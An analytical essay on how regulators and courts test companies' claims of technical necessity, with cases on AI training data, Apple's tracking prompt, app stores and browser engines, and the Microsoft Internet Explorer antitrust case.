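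A Dutch foundation asked another German court, in Schleswig, to stop Meta's AI training. In August 2025 the court dismissed the application because the foundation had waited too long, so it did not settle the question of necessity. According to Pesch, Meta told the court that it would not train its Llama models on data from partners or on technical logs of AI use because such data was useless for training. Meta's privacy policy, however, listed information from partners among the data it used to develop AI. A reviewer who asks about each category of data separately can sometimes get a company to give one up.

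Pesch proposes that developers first train and test models purely for research, which she argues the GDPR permits, and then give regulators the results. Her main concern is that models may reveal or invent facts about people, but the same experiments could also measure how much personal data a model needs. Even a research model uses the personal data whose necessity is in dispute, though a small one that the developer never releases would intrude much less than a commercial model.

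### The ICO asks for evidence about other sources

In a January 2024 consultation on scraping personal data from the web to train generative AI, Britain's ICO initially took the view that scraping was necessary, a position close to the one the Cologne court reached. Creative industries disagreed and submitted evidence of other methods. Publishers, for instance, can collect personal data directly from people and license it transparently to developers.

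By December 2024 the ICO no longer considered it settled that developers need to scrape the web for training data. In *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, it tells developers to "evidence why other available methods for data collection are not suitable". It also calls scraping for AI training high-risk and "invisible", because people often do not know it is happening and so cannot exercise their rights.

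The creative industries had a commercial interest in arguing that developers could license data, since they want developers to pay for their material. Their evidence showed that licensed data exists, but did not show that there is enough of it to train a leading model. Licensing does not necessarily solve the privacy problem either. *ICO Publishes Final Response to Consultation on Generative AI and Data Protection* cites the law professor Theodore Christakis, who pointed out that Italy's data protection authority had challenged this alternative days earlier, in a decision about the publisher GEDI. A newspaper may own the copyright in an article without being entitled to pass on personal data about everyone the article mentions.

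The British and German positions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different situations. The ICO was writing about data that developers take from other people's websites, while the German case concerned posts by Meta's own users, and Meta could offer those users a way to object. The EDPB considers a direct relationship with users relevant to necessity because it can affect which less intrusive means are available. Both the ICO and the German court put the burden of proof on the developer, but the ICO was setting out what it expects from developers in general, while the court had to decide within days whether Meta's evidence was good enough.

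### "Impossible" without copyrighted works

OpenAI made its best-known claim of technical necessity in December 2023, in written evidence to a UK House of Lords committee examining large language models. It said it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials" because copyright covers almost every form of human expression, including blog posts, forum posts and scraps of software code.

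Developers' claim that they need copyrighted works to train their models is probably true if taken literally, but it proves little. Copyright arises automatically, so it also covers works whose authors let anyone use them, such as Wikipedia articles and much open-source software. A developer can use these works without infringing copyright if it follows the licence. That most text is under copyright does not show that developers need to train on works without the owners' permission, which is the contested practice.

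OpenAI said that training only on public domain books and drawings from more than a century ago might make an interesting experiment but would not meet the needs of today's citizens. Few people would disagree, but this is the weakest alternative available. A stronger one would add modern works under open licences, government documents, and works the developer pays to use. OpenAI had already agreed in July 2023 to license part of the Associated Press's news archive.

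### The Common Pile experiment

In June 2025 Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester, Colin Raffel and colleagues tested part of that stronger alternative. They released the Common Pile, about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including scientific papers, computer code, old books, government documents and online forums. They accepted only works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose, and they did not pay for closed archives.

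The researchers then used a filtered version of this text to train two models called Comma. Each has about 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One model processed 1 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the other processed 2 trillion. A common estimate of the computing work is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²² operations for the larger run.

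The smaller Comma run took half as many operations as the larger one. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 120 times as many as the larger Comma run.

The team compared Comma with models of similar size trained on similar amounts of text, much of it unlicensed. These included the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's first Llama model and Llama 2. The Comma models performed about as well as these models overall. They tended to do better on programming and on exam-style questions about academic subjects, and worse on tests of common sense, such as choosing a plausible ending for a description of an ordinary scene. This pattern makes sense given that Comma's training data contained a great deal of code and science but few personal blogs or pages about hobbies.

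Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, a much newer model of similar size, did considerably better than Comma. But Alibaba trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the larger Comma run, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from unlicensed text.

### What the experiment refutes

The Comma models disprove any claim that unlicensed works are necessary to match these models' performance. They are much weaker evidence against claims that such works are necessary for better performance.

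| Claim: without unlicensed works, nobody can train... | Required level | Result of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| a model comparable to the early Llama models | Llama 2 7B | Refuted, apart from some weaknesses in everyday common sense |
| a small model as good as the best of 2025 | Qwen3 8B | Open; Comma scored lower but saw far less text |
| a leading model | The best models on the market | Open; the experiment was far too small |

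OpenAI's claim was about "today's leading AI models", which in December 2023 included its own GPT-4, a far stronger model than Llama 2 7B. The claim is also hard to test because "today's" refers to different models over time. Training a model as good as GPT-4 on openly licensed text would refute what OpenAI said in 2023, but the company could make the same claim about newer models. Before anyone runs the experiment, a reviewer should therefore specify which date the claim refers to and what scores the new model must reach.

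Comparing Comma with models of equal size trained on similar amounts of text is more informative than Comma's existence alone, because it suggests how much performance a developer loses by giving up unlicensed works. But the competing models were older, and the Comma team had learned from two more years of research on filtering and training, which may have hidden some of the disadvantage of the data. In a fairer test, the researchers trained smaller models with the same method on different collections. Models trained on the Common Pile did better than those trained on other openly licensed collections, but models trained on FineWeb, a filtered collection of ordinary web pages, generally did better still.

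It is also unclear whether the gap would grow with scale. The Common Pile's eight terabytes of text come to about 2 trillion tokens before filtering, at roughly four bytes per token, while Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion. A developer who wanted to train a much larger model on the Common Pile would have to repeat the same text many times, and the model would learn less from each repetition. Synthetic text could make up the shortfall, but the new model would still depend indirectly on unlicensed works if the model that generated the text was trained on them. However, the Common Pile contains only what a group of researchers could collect without paying, and a large company could buy much more.

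In September 2025, two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a larger model trained under a looser rule. It has up to 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same estimate, training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, 75 times as many as the larger Comma run. The developers excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including those that opted out only after their text was collected. Apertus is good evidence that a developer can respect opt-outs at a much larger scale. But not opting out is different from granting a licence, so Apertus does not show that the Common Pile result holds for larger models.

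Neither the Common Pile nor Apertus shows that developers can do without personal data. Open licences deal with copyright, and the Common Pile contains forum posts and parliamentary debates that name living people. The Apertus team removed some personal identifiers, such as email addresses, but a text can identify someone without them. To test whether developers need personal data, researchers would have to remove it from a training collection and measure the effect on the model's performance.

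For copyrighted works, the remaining alternative is to pay. In June 2025, Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, ruled on a case that authors had brought against Meta. He called it ridiculous to argue that requiring permission would stop AI development, and wrote that if copyrighted works are as necessary as the companies say, the companies will find a way to compensate the owners. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors had not produced enough evidence that its models harmed the market for their books.

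## Comparison with other products and other designs

Regulators can sometimes test a claim of necessity against products already on sale, whereas researchers had to train new models to test the claim about copyrighted works. If a rival manages without the contested practice, or the company itself does in another product, the company has to explain why it cannot do so here. Apple has faced this kind of comparison in disputes over three iPhone features: the window in which apps ask permission to track people, the rule that apps must come from Apple's store, and the rule that browsers must use Apple's software for displaying web pages.

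### The conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison is most informative if the other product faces the same threat, has similar users and operates at a similar scale. Differences in threat are easy to miss because attackers may ignore a badly protected product that few people own. The number of successful attacks depends on two things:

successful attacks = attempts × (1 − share of attempts stopped).

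Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year for every 10,000 phones of one brand, and the phone's defences stop 99% of them. Ten attacks succeed. A laptop from the same company attracts only 200 attempts per 10,000 machines and stops 95%, so ten attacks succeed there too. The two products look equally safe, but if the company gave the phone the laptop's defences, 50 attacks would succeed instead of ten. (These numbers are invented. In real disputes, the number of attempts is often unknown.)

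Two products may not be comparable if their users or scale differ. An office worker with an IT department may handle a security warning better than a child, and a company that can inspect a thousand apps by hand may be unable to inspect a million.

The best comparison is often another of the company's own products that works without the practice. The company has the same engineers for both products and the same reputation to protect, and it has usually told customers that the other product is safe. It can still argue that it accepts a lower standard of security for that product, but it then has to say so publicly.

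### Apple's tracking prompt in France

In April 2021 Apple introduced App Tracking Transparency (ATT) on iPhones and iPads. Each device has an advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognise the device across apps. An app can read the code only if the user agrees in a prompt designed by Apple, which asks whether to let the app track the user's activity "across other companies' apps and websites". Publishers can add a short explanation to the prompt. If they do not show the prompt, Apple can remove their app from its store.

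French advertising associations complained to the competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, in October 2020, before Apple launched the prompt. According to the authority, Apple defended the prompt as a remedy for a "market failing". It said people did not know how much companies tracked them, often "surreptitiously", and existing rules gave them too little control. Apple argued that a simple, standard question would let people choose, and that no less restrictive measure could achieve the same result.

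The authority asked the CNIL for its opinion twice. In December 2020 the CNIL gave a largely favourable opinion. It liked that refusing was as easy as accepting, and that the prompt openly mentioned tracking. It also thought the prompt could help small publishers obtain legally valid consent if they could add the information the law requires. Apple had said developers would have "complete freedom" over the part of the text they could edit.

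In May 2022 the CNIL found that the prompt in use gave developers too little space for the required information and apparently did not let them insert a link to the rest. They therefore had to show a second window of their own to obtain valid consent. Users could refuse tracking in the first window alone, but had to agree to it in both. The CNIL called this an "unnecessary and artificial complexity" and proposed a "marginal improvement", chiefly a clickable link, so that one window could replace the two.

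The Autorité de la concurrence found it hard to see how Apple's prompt could be necessary to repair a failure of privacy protection when the prompt itself fell short of the legal minimum. Apple did not dispute that the prompt could not produce valid consent, but said it was never meant to help publishers comply with the law. This answer has some force. Publishers design their own consent windows and earn more when people accept, so a second question in plainer words might protect users even if their answer has no legal effect. But this only justifies the plainer wording, and does not explain why Apple had to ask the question in a separate window.

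The authority also compared the prompt with what Apple did for its own advertising. Until September 2021, Apple personalised the ads in its App Store by default. To stop this, users had to find a setting at the end of the privacy menu, while the setting for other companies' tracking was second from the top. Investigators asked for internal documents supporting this layout, and Apple provided none. From September 2021, Apple asked for consent, but in a single window that used the term "personalised ads". In December 2022, the CNIL fined Apple for not asking earlier.

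Apple objected that the comparison was unfair because tracking combines data from many companies, which poses a different threat from Apple's use of data from its own services. The authority replied that French law requires consent for both, and that a single company with detailed records of someone's purchases and downloads may pose just as great a risk. It added that only about 20% of users agreed to Apple's personalised ads, a smaller share than agreed to tracking by other apps. This is weak evidence against Apple's view that people particularly dislike tracking by third parties, because the two consent windows were worded differently.

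Android phones served as a third comparison. Criteo, an advertising company, reported that the number of ads it placed in iPhone apps fell by 61% between February and August 2021, while the number in Android apps rose by 5%. A general slump in advertising would have affected both, so Apple's tracking prompt probably caused the fall. The figures are good evidence of harm to advertisers, but they are not evidence against Apple's privacy claim, because a successful privacy measure would also reduce tracking.

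The consent rates are more useful for judging the CNIL's alternative. In 2022 between 35% and 47% of users accepted Apple's prompt, according to publishers, while between 65% and 83% accepted the publishers' own windows. Suppose that 70% accept the publisher's window, 40% accept Apple's, and the two answers are unrelated. The publisher then gets the identifier from

0.70 × 0.40 = 0.28, or 28% of users.

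This is close to what the publisher of the *Daily Mail* reported in October 2022, when the identifier was available for 27% of its ad requests, down from 68% before the prompt. If a single window in Apple's wording still persuaded 40% to accept, the publisher would regain 12 of the 42 percentage points it had lost, and Apple's question would account for the other 30. People who accept one window are probably more likely to accept the other, so the effect of asking twice would be even smaller. On these assumptions, Apple could have adopted the CNIL's proposal and kept most of the reduction in tracking. A trial of both designs with users would have been better evidence than this rough calculation or the CNIL's judgement.

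On 31 March 2025 the Autorité de la concurrence fined Apple €150 million. Its case summary, *Targeted advertising*, says the fine covered April 2021 to July 2023. Apple said it was disappointed and noted that the authority had not required any specific change to the prompt. Mobile Dev Memo's *Apple forced to restructure ATT* considers this a weakness of the French decision.

### Italy's ruling and Germany's settlement

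Italy's competition authority fined Apple a further €98.6 million in December 2025 after a complaint from Meta. The authority did not object to Apple's aim of protecting privacy, but found that Apple could have protected users equally well by letting developers obtain consent "in a single step" (Italian Competition Authority, 2025).

The AGCM made more use of the comparison with Android, where the publisher's window is enough. AGCM's *Bollettino N. 49* (2025) uses an advertising trade association's figures to estimate that developers can read the identifiers of 70–80% of Android users. Developers the authority consulted reported that 25–49% of iPhone users accepted Apple's prompt. Many of these figures came from companies that lose money because of the prompt, including Meta, but Apple's own estimate was only 45–50%. As in France, the comparison measured the cost to developers and did not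 show whether Android users had the same privacy.

Apple and Meta both claimed support from an opinion by Italy's data protection authority, according to MediaLaws' *Privacy Protection or Abuse of a Dominant Position?*. The authority welcomed safeguards beyond the legal minimum, but described them as Apple's choice and thought that developers could request separate consents in one step. *Apple fined €98m in Italy for abusive app-tracking rules* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2025) reported that the AGCM ordered Apple to end the practice immediately and that Apple said it would appeal. Earlier that year, Apple had warned that regulatory pressure might force it to withdraw the feature from the EU, according to MacRumors' *Apple Hit With Supersized Fine in Italy Over an iPhone Privacy Feature* (2025).

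Apple agreed to redesign its App Tracking Transparency (ATT) prompt in a settlement with Germany's Bundeskartellamt, which closed its investigation in August 2026 without a fine or a finding that Apple had broken the law. Publishers can use one prompt for both consents. PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026) reports that they will have up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, and a button leading to further information and settings. The button does much the same job as the link the CNIL had suggested four years earlier. The settlement binds Apple only in Germany, but the changes will apply in almost all EU countries, according to Reuters' *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says*.

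Apple's agreement to build the combined prompt is strong evidence that it can. It is less certain that the new version will protect people as well as the old one. It drops the word "tracking", which German publishers considered alarming but the CNIL had praised as essential information. A publisher that depends on advertising can also use its 4,000 characters to argue for consent. The CNIL's assurance that users would remain protected was about a smaller change than this one.

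The Bundeskartellamt's reason for the larger change was another comparison with Apple's own advertising. In its preliminary view, the ATT prompt steered people towards refusing, while Apple's prompt for its own ads steered them towards accepting. For example, Pixel Envy's *After Regulator’s Investigation, Apple Will Make Changes to App Tracking Transparency Prompts* points out that the option to refuse came first in the prompt for other companies and last in Apple's own. If only about 20% of users accepted Apple's ads, as the French authority reported, the steering was not very effective. But one would expect a company that believes its wording and layout are necessary for a free choice to use them in its own prompts. German data protection authorities gave Apple some support, viewing ATT favourably because not all publishers obey the law, though they did not think data protection law required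 it.

### iPhone apps and the Mac

Epic Games added its own payment system to its video game *Fortnite* to avoid Apple's 30% commission. Apple removed the game from the App Store, and Epic sued Apple in California in August 2020. Among other things, Epic challenged the rule that iPhone owners could get apps only through that store. Apple said the rule kept users safe.

Epic's best comparison was with Apple's own Mac. Mac owners can install programs from Apple's store or directly from a developer's website. For programs from outside the store, Apple offers a process called notarization. The developer sends the program to Apple, Apple's computers scan it for malicious code without requiring human review, and the Mac checks for Apple's approval before opening it. For iPhone apps, Apple used both automated checks and human reviewers.

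At the May 2021 trial in *Epic Games v. Apple*, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, testified that the Mac had an unacceptable amount of malware, much more than the iPhone. Apple also argued that phones face a different threat, because people carry them everywhere, keep sensitive data on them and install more apps. These are sensible reasons to want stronger protection for a phone, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers gave little weight to Federighi's claim about Mac malware. In her September 2021 judgment, she suspected him of "stretching the truth", noting that he had said before the trial that he had no data comparing the two. Apple had tools for measuring malware on Macs but not on iPhones, and had always told customers that the Mac was safe.

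The security experts disagreed about what Apple's control of the store added to the iPhone's security. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who testified for Epic, said that most of that security comes from the operating system. For instance, the system confines each app to its own part of the phone and blocks it from using the camera without the user's permission. These protections work wherever the app comes from. Aviel Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, who testified for Apple, emphasised attacks that deceive the user. An app that imitates a bank and asks for a password may do nothing that the operating system forbids, but a human reviewer may notice that the developer is not the bank.

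The judge accepted that human review helps against such attacks. The Mac's system lacked it for programs from outside the store, so the Mac example did not fully rebut Apple's claim. Epic replied that Apple could add human review to notarization. Federighi had confirmed that Apple could review an app and then return it to the developer to distribute elsewhere. The judge wrote that other models could readily achieve the same ends, although Apple was not using them.

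Epic still lost on this point, and the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit upheld the result in April 2023. Under US antitrust law, Epic had to prove that its alternative would be "virtually as effective" as Apple's rule without significantly increasing Apple's costs. Much of its failure concerned money rather than security. Reviewing apps that other stores sell costs money, and Epic had not explained how Apple would be paid for that work or for developers' use of its technology.

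The courts also used the comparison with Android in Apple's favour. Android phones allow apps from outside Google's store, so customers can choose between an open system and a closed one. Making Apple open the iPhone would remove this choice. This reasoning justifies the restriction as a feature that distinguishes Apple's product, but does not show that a phone needs the restriction to be secure. A company with no open rival could not use this argument.

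The US Supreme Court declined to hear Epic v. Apple in January 2024. Epic won only its claim under California law against Apple's ban on developers telling customers about other ways to pay. Apple's response to the resulting order led to a contempt ruling in 2025.

The EU's Digital Markets Act has since provided a better comparison by making Apple allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU from March 2024. Apple checks the apps in those stores with automated scans and human review, and it charges developers fees. This is close to the alternative that Epic described, but it adds a way for Apple to be paid, which Epic's version lacked. It shows that the design is workable, though Apple maintains that it exposes users to greater risks. Because both kinds of store run on the same phones, figures on fraud and malicious apps from each would be much more informative than anything about the Mac.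 The analysis would still have to account for differences between users, since people who seek out another store may be more experienced or more willing to take risks.

### Browser engines on the iPhone

A browser engine is the software that turns a website's code into the page on the screen. Chrome normally uses Blink and Firefox uses Gecko, but Apple has required every browser on the iPhone to use Apple's WebKit engine, so Chrome on an iPhone combines Google's features with Apple's engine. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated this rule and published its final report, *Mobile browsers and cloud gaming*, in March 2025.

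Apple bases its security argument on the fact that a browser engine runs code from any website a person visits, including malicious ones. To run this code quickly, the engine translates it into machine instructions while the page is open. This requires a privilege that Apple denies to ordinary iPhone apps, because an attacker who took control of such an app could use the privilege to run their own code. Apple preferred to give the privilege only to an engine it controlled, which also meant it could repair a flaw in every browser at once.

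Other engines are easier to compare fairly than other app stores. The same malicious page can attack Safari on an iPhone, Chrome on an Android phone and Firefox on a Mac. People also use Chrome on Android phones in much the same way as Safari on iPhones, and at an even larger scale. In an earlier study of phone software, in 2022, the CMA had seen no evidence of material differences in security between WebKit and the main alternatives. In the final report, it concluded that the rule harmed competition between browsers, and Apple's security case did not persuade it that a complete ban was needed. Apple could instead set minimum security standards for other engines, like those it had already published in the EU, where it has allowed other engines since March 2024.

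The time a company takes to fix flaws is a more informative measure of a browser engine's security than the number of known flaws, which can mislead because it depends partly on how hard people have looked for them. In 2022 Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for security flaws, published figures on the flaws it had reported over the previous three years. Users of Chrome received a fix after 30 days on average, users of Firefox after 38 and users of WebKit after 73. Most of WebKit's delay came after Apple's engineers had made the fix public in the engine's source code, where attackers could study it. Apple normally delivered WebKit fixes to iPhones in updates to the whole operating system, whereas Google can update Chrome separately.

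These figures came from a competitor and covered only 75 flaws, eight of them in Firefox, but they weaken the argument that central control means faster protection. A ban on other engines also prevents people from escaping a flaw in WebKit by switching browsers.

Apple's argument was stronger for developers other than Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox. Those two have large security teams, but a rule that admits any browser engine would also admit careless developers. Evidence about Chrome refutes the claim that Apple must keep Google out to protect iPhone users, but it cannot show that other developers' engines would be safe. Apple could deal with that risk by enforcing minimum standards. How well the standards work would depend on how well someone can inspect an engine from outside, which is harder to judge than a record of past repairs.

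The CMA recommended using its new powers over large technology companies rather than ordering Apple to lift the rule. In October 2025, it used those powers to designate Apple's mobile platform for special regulation.

### Who had to prove that the alternative was as good

In the American case, Epic had to prove its case for an alternative, notarization with human review, and this burden probably decided the argument about security. The judge distrusted Apple's comparison with the Mac and thought that other models could work. If Apple had instead had to show that Epic's alternative would be less safe, it would have needed data on malicious iPhone apps that it did not collect. Apple might still have won by citing its costs or the competition with Android.

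French and Italian law put Apple in a harder position. France's Autorité de la concurrence held that a dominant company must in principle supply evidence that its terms are necessary and proportionate. Apple complained that the investigators had reversed the burden of proof, because they should have shown an abuse before asking Apple to justify its terms. The authority answered that necessity was part of deciding whether the terms were unfair. Italy's AGCM likewise treated a lack of necessity as one of three conditions for an abuse, along with unilateral imposition and harm to trading partners.

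The burden of proof mattered less in France than this dispute suggests. Apple accepted that its prompt could not produce valid consent, and the CNIL had proposed a specific change that it said would preserve users' protection. The advertising associations could probably have proved their case with the same evidence. This would have been harder under the American standard if Apple had presented a user trial showing that a combined prompt confused people, but Apple relied mainly on arguments about the design.

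The British investigation had no claimant to bear the burden of proof. The CMA was examining a market and had not accused Apple of breaking the law, so it had to decide for itself, on the balance of probabilities, whether Apple's rule harmed competition. It could demand information from Apple and its rivals, and it did not have to rule for Apple just because a rival's case had a gap. Under the American test, a browser maker could have cited Chrome's record on Android as evidence of security, but it would also have had to address Apple's cost of opening the iPhone to other engines and checking them, and Epic's case failed on a similar point.

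## Building the alternative and measuring the practice

When a challenger points to another product, the company can reply that its own is different, as Apple did when Epic pointed to the Mac. That reply is harder to make if someone has built the version the company calls impossible. The researchers who trained models on openly licensed text tried to do this, as did a computer scientist who removed the browser from Windows 98 for the US government. A simpler method is to measure the practice's effects from outside, without changing the product. Customers of Comcast, an American internet provider, did this in 2007 when their file transfers kept failing.

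### The browser that Microsoft called part of Windows

In May 1998 the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Microsoft under antitrust law. In the mid-1990s most people browsed the web with Netscape Navigator, which ran on Windows and on other operating systems. If developers wrote their programs to run on Navigator, customers would have less reason to buy Windows. Microsoft made PC makers take its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows and did not let them remove it. Few PC makers wanted to install a second browser, because customers confused by having two would call their support lines.

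Microsoft replied that Internet Explorer was part of Windows 98 and that nobody could remove it without damaging the system. The company was claiming that the alternative design, Windows 98 without a browser, could not work properly.

Windows 95 worked without a browser. The first version sold in shops didn't include one, and Microsoft later advertised how easily customers could uninstall Internet Explorer. But from August 1996 Microsoft's programmers put browser code into the same files as code that Windows needed for other things. One file, SHDOCVW.DLL, drew both the browser's window frames and the Start menu, so deleting it to remove the browser would also remove the menu. Microsoft dropped the uninstall option in Windows 98, and refused when the PC maker Gateway asked for a way to uninstall the browser.

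Customers could not remove Microsoft's browser from Windows by deleting its files, but only because Microsoft had put browser code and Windows code in the same files. Programmers can put a routine in almost any file without changing what the routine does. The trial judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, found that Microsoft mixed the code mainly so that deleting the browser would cripple Windows.

### What Felten's program changed

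The Justice Department hired Edward Felten, an assistant professor of computer science at Princeton, to find out whether Internet Explorer could be removed from Windows. He and two assistants wrote a prototype removal program. In August 1998, under a court order, Microsoft gave him parts of the source code. But he had been using a work PC without Internet Explorer since April, so he had managed some form of removal before he saw the code.

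According to *Testimony of Edward W. Felten*, the finished program deleted Internet Explorer's icons and its main program file. It edited the Registry, where Windows keeps its settings, so that Windows stopped using Internet Explorer to open certain kinds of files. It also altered two of the shared files that came with Windows and added a small new one.

The most important alteration affected how Windows opened web addresses. When someone clicked on an address, Windows called a function to locate a component that could fetch the page, normally a part of Internet Explorer. Felten replaced this function with one that usually returned a "not found" result. Windows then passed the address to the user's chosen browser, such as Navigator.

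Felten left almost all of the shared code in place because other companies' programs relied on it. Microsoft's handbook told developers to do the same when they wrote uninstall programs. He also kept Windows Update, which downloaded fixes from a Microsoft website that worked only with Internet Explorer, but users could no longer browse the rest of the web from its window. A second program restored Internet Explorer.

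Felten had listed 21 ways to start browsing the web in Windows 98. After he ran a revised version of the program on a PC with no other software, none of them worked. He also ran ten of Microsoft's speed tests. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Windows was faster without the browser on six, slightly slower on three and about the same on one. After starting up, it used 29.8 megabytes of memory instead of 35.6, a saving of 16%, although Felten and the judge both put it at about 20%.

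A prototype like this can prove a company wrong but cannot prove it right. Microsoft could always have shipped Felten's version or something better, so in the notation used earlier:

s(best possible design) ≥ s(prototype).

A prototype that reaches the required level L shows that the alternative is possible, but one that falls short does not show that it is impossible, because a better team might succeed.

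Felten's program worked on a PC with only Windows 98 installed, and he said he had not designed it for anything more. Customers install other software, so a commercial version would have needed much more testing. Jackson concluded that Microsoft could easily improve on the prototype because it knew its own product better. This inference was reasonable, but nobody had tested it.

### What counts as removing a browser

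In a reply printed in The Register's *Microsoft Memo* (1999), Microsoft said the program did not remove Internet Explorer and did "not even fully hide access" to it. It added that the government wanted nearly every line of code in the supposedly separate product to stay in Windows. Both sides were describing the same PC but meant different things by "removed".

| Meaning of "removed" | How to check | Windows 98 after Felten's program |
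|---|---|---|
| Users no longer see the browser | Look for icons and menu entries | Removed |
| The browsing code no longer runs | Try every way of starting it | Removed for the 21 ways Felten knew; Microsoft said it had found others |
| The code is no longer on the disk | Compare the files | Mostly still there |

Jackson chose the second meaning. He reasoned that code on a disk does nothing until the computer loads and runs it, and that customers choose software for what it does. Microsoft's point about the remaining code was fair, but it would apply to almost any program. Word processors and games all use the Windows code that detects key presses, and nobody considers that code part of a game. Microsoft gave the judge no way to distinguish the browser's code sharing from this ordinary kind.

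The second meaning also suited the harm in the case, since PC makers' support costs depended on what customers could open. A company worried about security flaws in the browser's code might have needed the third, because another program could still use that code. In *Declaration Of Edward W. Felten*, written for the later argument about remedies, Felten supported a definition of access that included starting a program directly or indirectly. Indirect starts matter because a click on a menu entry may open a file that in turn opens the browser.

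This meaning is difficult to test because the list of ways to start the browser may be incomplete. James Allchin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Windows, showed that adding a Registry entry by hand could bring the browser back. A Microsoft lawyer had Felten press two keys after running Windows Update, and a web page opened, but that PC had another browser installed. Jackson thought these demonstrations proved at most that Felten did not know every way to start the browser. Microsoft alone decided which ways to document, so it would always have an advantage in finding more.

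### The video of February 1999

Microsoft also said that Felten's program made Windows slower. On 1 February 1999 it played the court a video in which an employee, Yusuf Mehdi, opened Windows Update on a PC. Mehdi said that running Felten's program was the only change made to the PC, and blamed it for the long delay shown in the video.

The next day a government lawyer questioned Allchin about the video, which he had presented in evidence. The window title in the video was not the one that appeared on other PCs after Felten's program had run. Allchin first said that his staff must have filmed the wrong PC, and later gave a different explanation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, which quotes the transcript, he admitted that the video showed several PCs, that some had extra software and that someone had edited the Registry. The number of desktop icons changed during the video.

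Allchin also agreed that nobody could prove such a slowdown on a PC connected to the internet. The connection may be slow, so even an undoctored film of a single PC would have been poor evidence. A fair test would repeat the same tasks offline on identical PCs, with and without the browser. Felten's speed tests, which used programs Microsoft had written, came much closer to this.

The errors in the video did not discredit all of it. The video also showed someone browsing the web after running the removal program, and Microsoft pointed out in its memo that the government had never challenged that part.

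### Evidence from Apple, IBM and Windows 95

Witnesses from two companies that made other operating systems testified for the government. Avadis Tevanian of Apple said that the Mac's operating system kept working if someone removed the browsers that came with it, and that Apple allowed resellers to remove them. John Soyring of IBM said his company had not found it technically necessary to integrate a browser with its operating system.

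Both companies competed with Microsoft, but anyone could check Tevanian's claim by deleting a browser from a Mac. The companies' evidence made it hard to argue that operating systems in general need a built-in browser. It could not show that Windows 98, as Microsoft had built it, would work without one, but Felten's program provided that evidence.

The most damaging comparison came from Allchin himself, who agreed under cross-examination that a customer who bought Windows 95 and then added Internet Explorer 4 got the same integration of web features as a customer who bought Windows 98. The government's lawyer took him through 19 features, and Allchin said the difference was one of distribution. The combination lacked a few features, such as Windows Update, but Felten testified that Internet Explorer 5 later supplied most of them.

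Microsoft could give the integrated browser to people who wanted it without making everyone else take it. Integration may well have benefited those people, but Microsoft's evidence of benefits did not show that it was necessary to force the browser on everyone.

### The 2001 appeal, claim by claim

Jackson found in November 1999 that Microsoft had no technical justification for refusing to supply Windows without the browser. The following year he ruled that Microsoft had broken the law and ordered it split into two companies. In June 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld part of his decision.

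| Claim against Microsoft | Microsoft's answer | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| It dropped the uninstall option in Windows 98 | No specific justification | Unlawful |
| It mixed browser code with Windows code | Denied it; no specific justification | Unlawful |
| Windows sometimes opened Internet Explorer when the user had chosen another browser | Some features needed functions that Navigator lacked | Not liable |
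| PC makers could not remove icons or promote rivals on the desktop and during first start-up | Copyright, and a stable and familiar system | Unlawful |
| PC makers could not make their own interface replace the desktop automatically | This would drastically alter a copyrighted work | Lawful |
| Internet providers had to promote Internet Explorer almost exclusively | To keep developers focused on Windows | Unlawful |
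| It gave the browser away free | An attractive price is not an offence | Lawful |
| It misled developers about whether its Java tools produced programs for other systems | No legitimate purpose | Unlawful |
| It tried to monopolise the browser market | Denied it | Reversed; the plaintiffs had not defined the market |
| It tied the browser to Windows | The two were not separate products | Sent back for a fuller assessment |

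Microsoft lost on the uninstall option and the mixed code because it did not try to justify either. Its witnesses praised integration in general terms, but its lawyers never explained how these two choices produced any of the benefits. They argued that the same lines of code served both the browser and Windows, but the judges found conflicting testimony on this, including Felten's about SHDOCVW.DLL, and let Jackson's finding stand. Neither ruling depended on how well the removal program worked.

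Microsoft gave technical reasons for overriding the user's choice of browser, which it said happened in only a few of nearly 30 ways of reaching the web. Windows Help and Windows Update relied on ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that Navigator did not support. When someone typed a web address into a folder window, Windows used Internet Explorer so that the page would open in the same window.

American law then required the plaintiffs to rebut these reasons and to show that the harm outweighed the benefit. They offered the appeals court no rebuttal, so Microsoft was not held liable for the override. The judges accepted the justification without testing it, which makes the ruling weak evidence that the override was technically necessary.

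The plaintiffs had evidence for at least a partial rebuttal. Felten had switched off the override in an experiment and reported that the only apparent effect was that Navigator opened instead. But he had also confirmed that Navigator could not use the Windows Update site or show pages inside a folder window. A careful rebuttal might therefore have succeeded for ordinary web searches but failed for Windows Update.

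The government dropped the tying claim that September. The appeals court had also thrown out the order to split Microsoft, and a new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, had to decide what the company should do instead.

### Why the remedies trial went the other way

The federal government and nine states settled with Microsoft in November 2001, but nine other states and the District of Columbia refused. They wanted Microsoft to offer a version of Windows from which PC makers could delete the code of any Microsoft "middleware". The term covered software, such as browsers and media players, that offers functions other programs can build on. After 32 days of hearings, Kollar-Kotelly (2002) rejected this proposal in *New York v. Microsoft Corp*.

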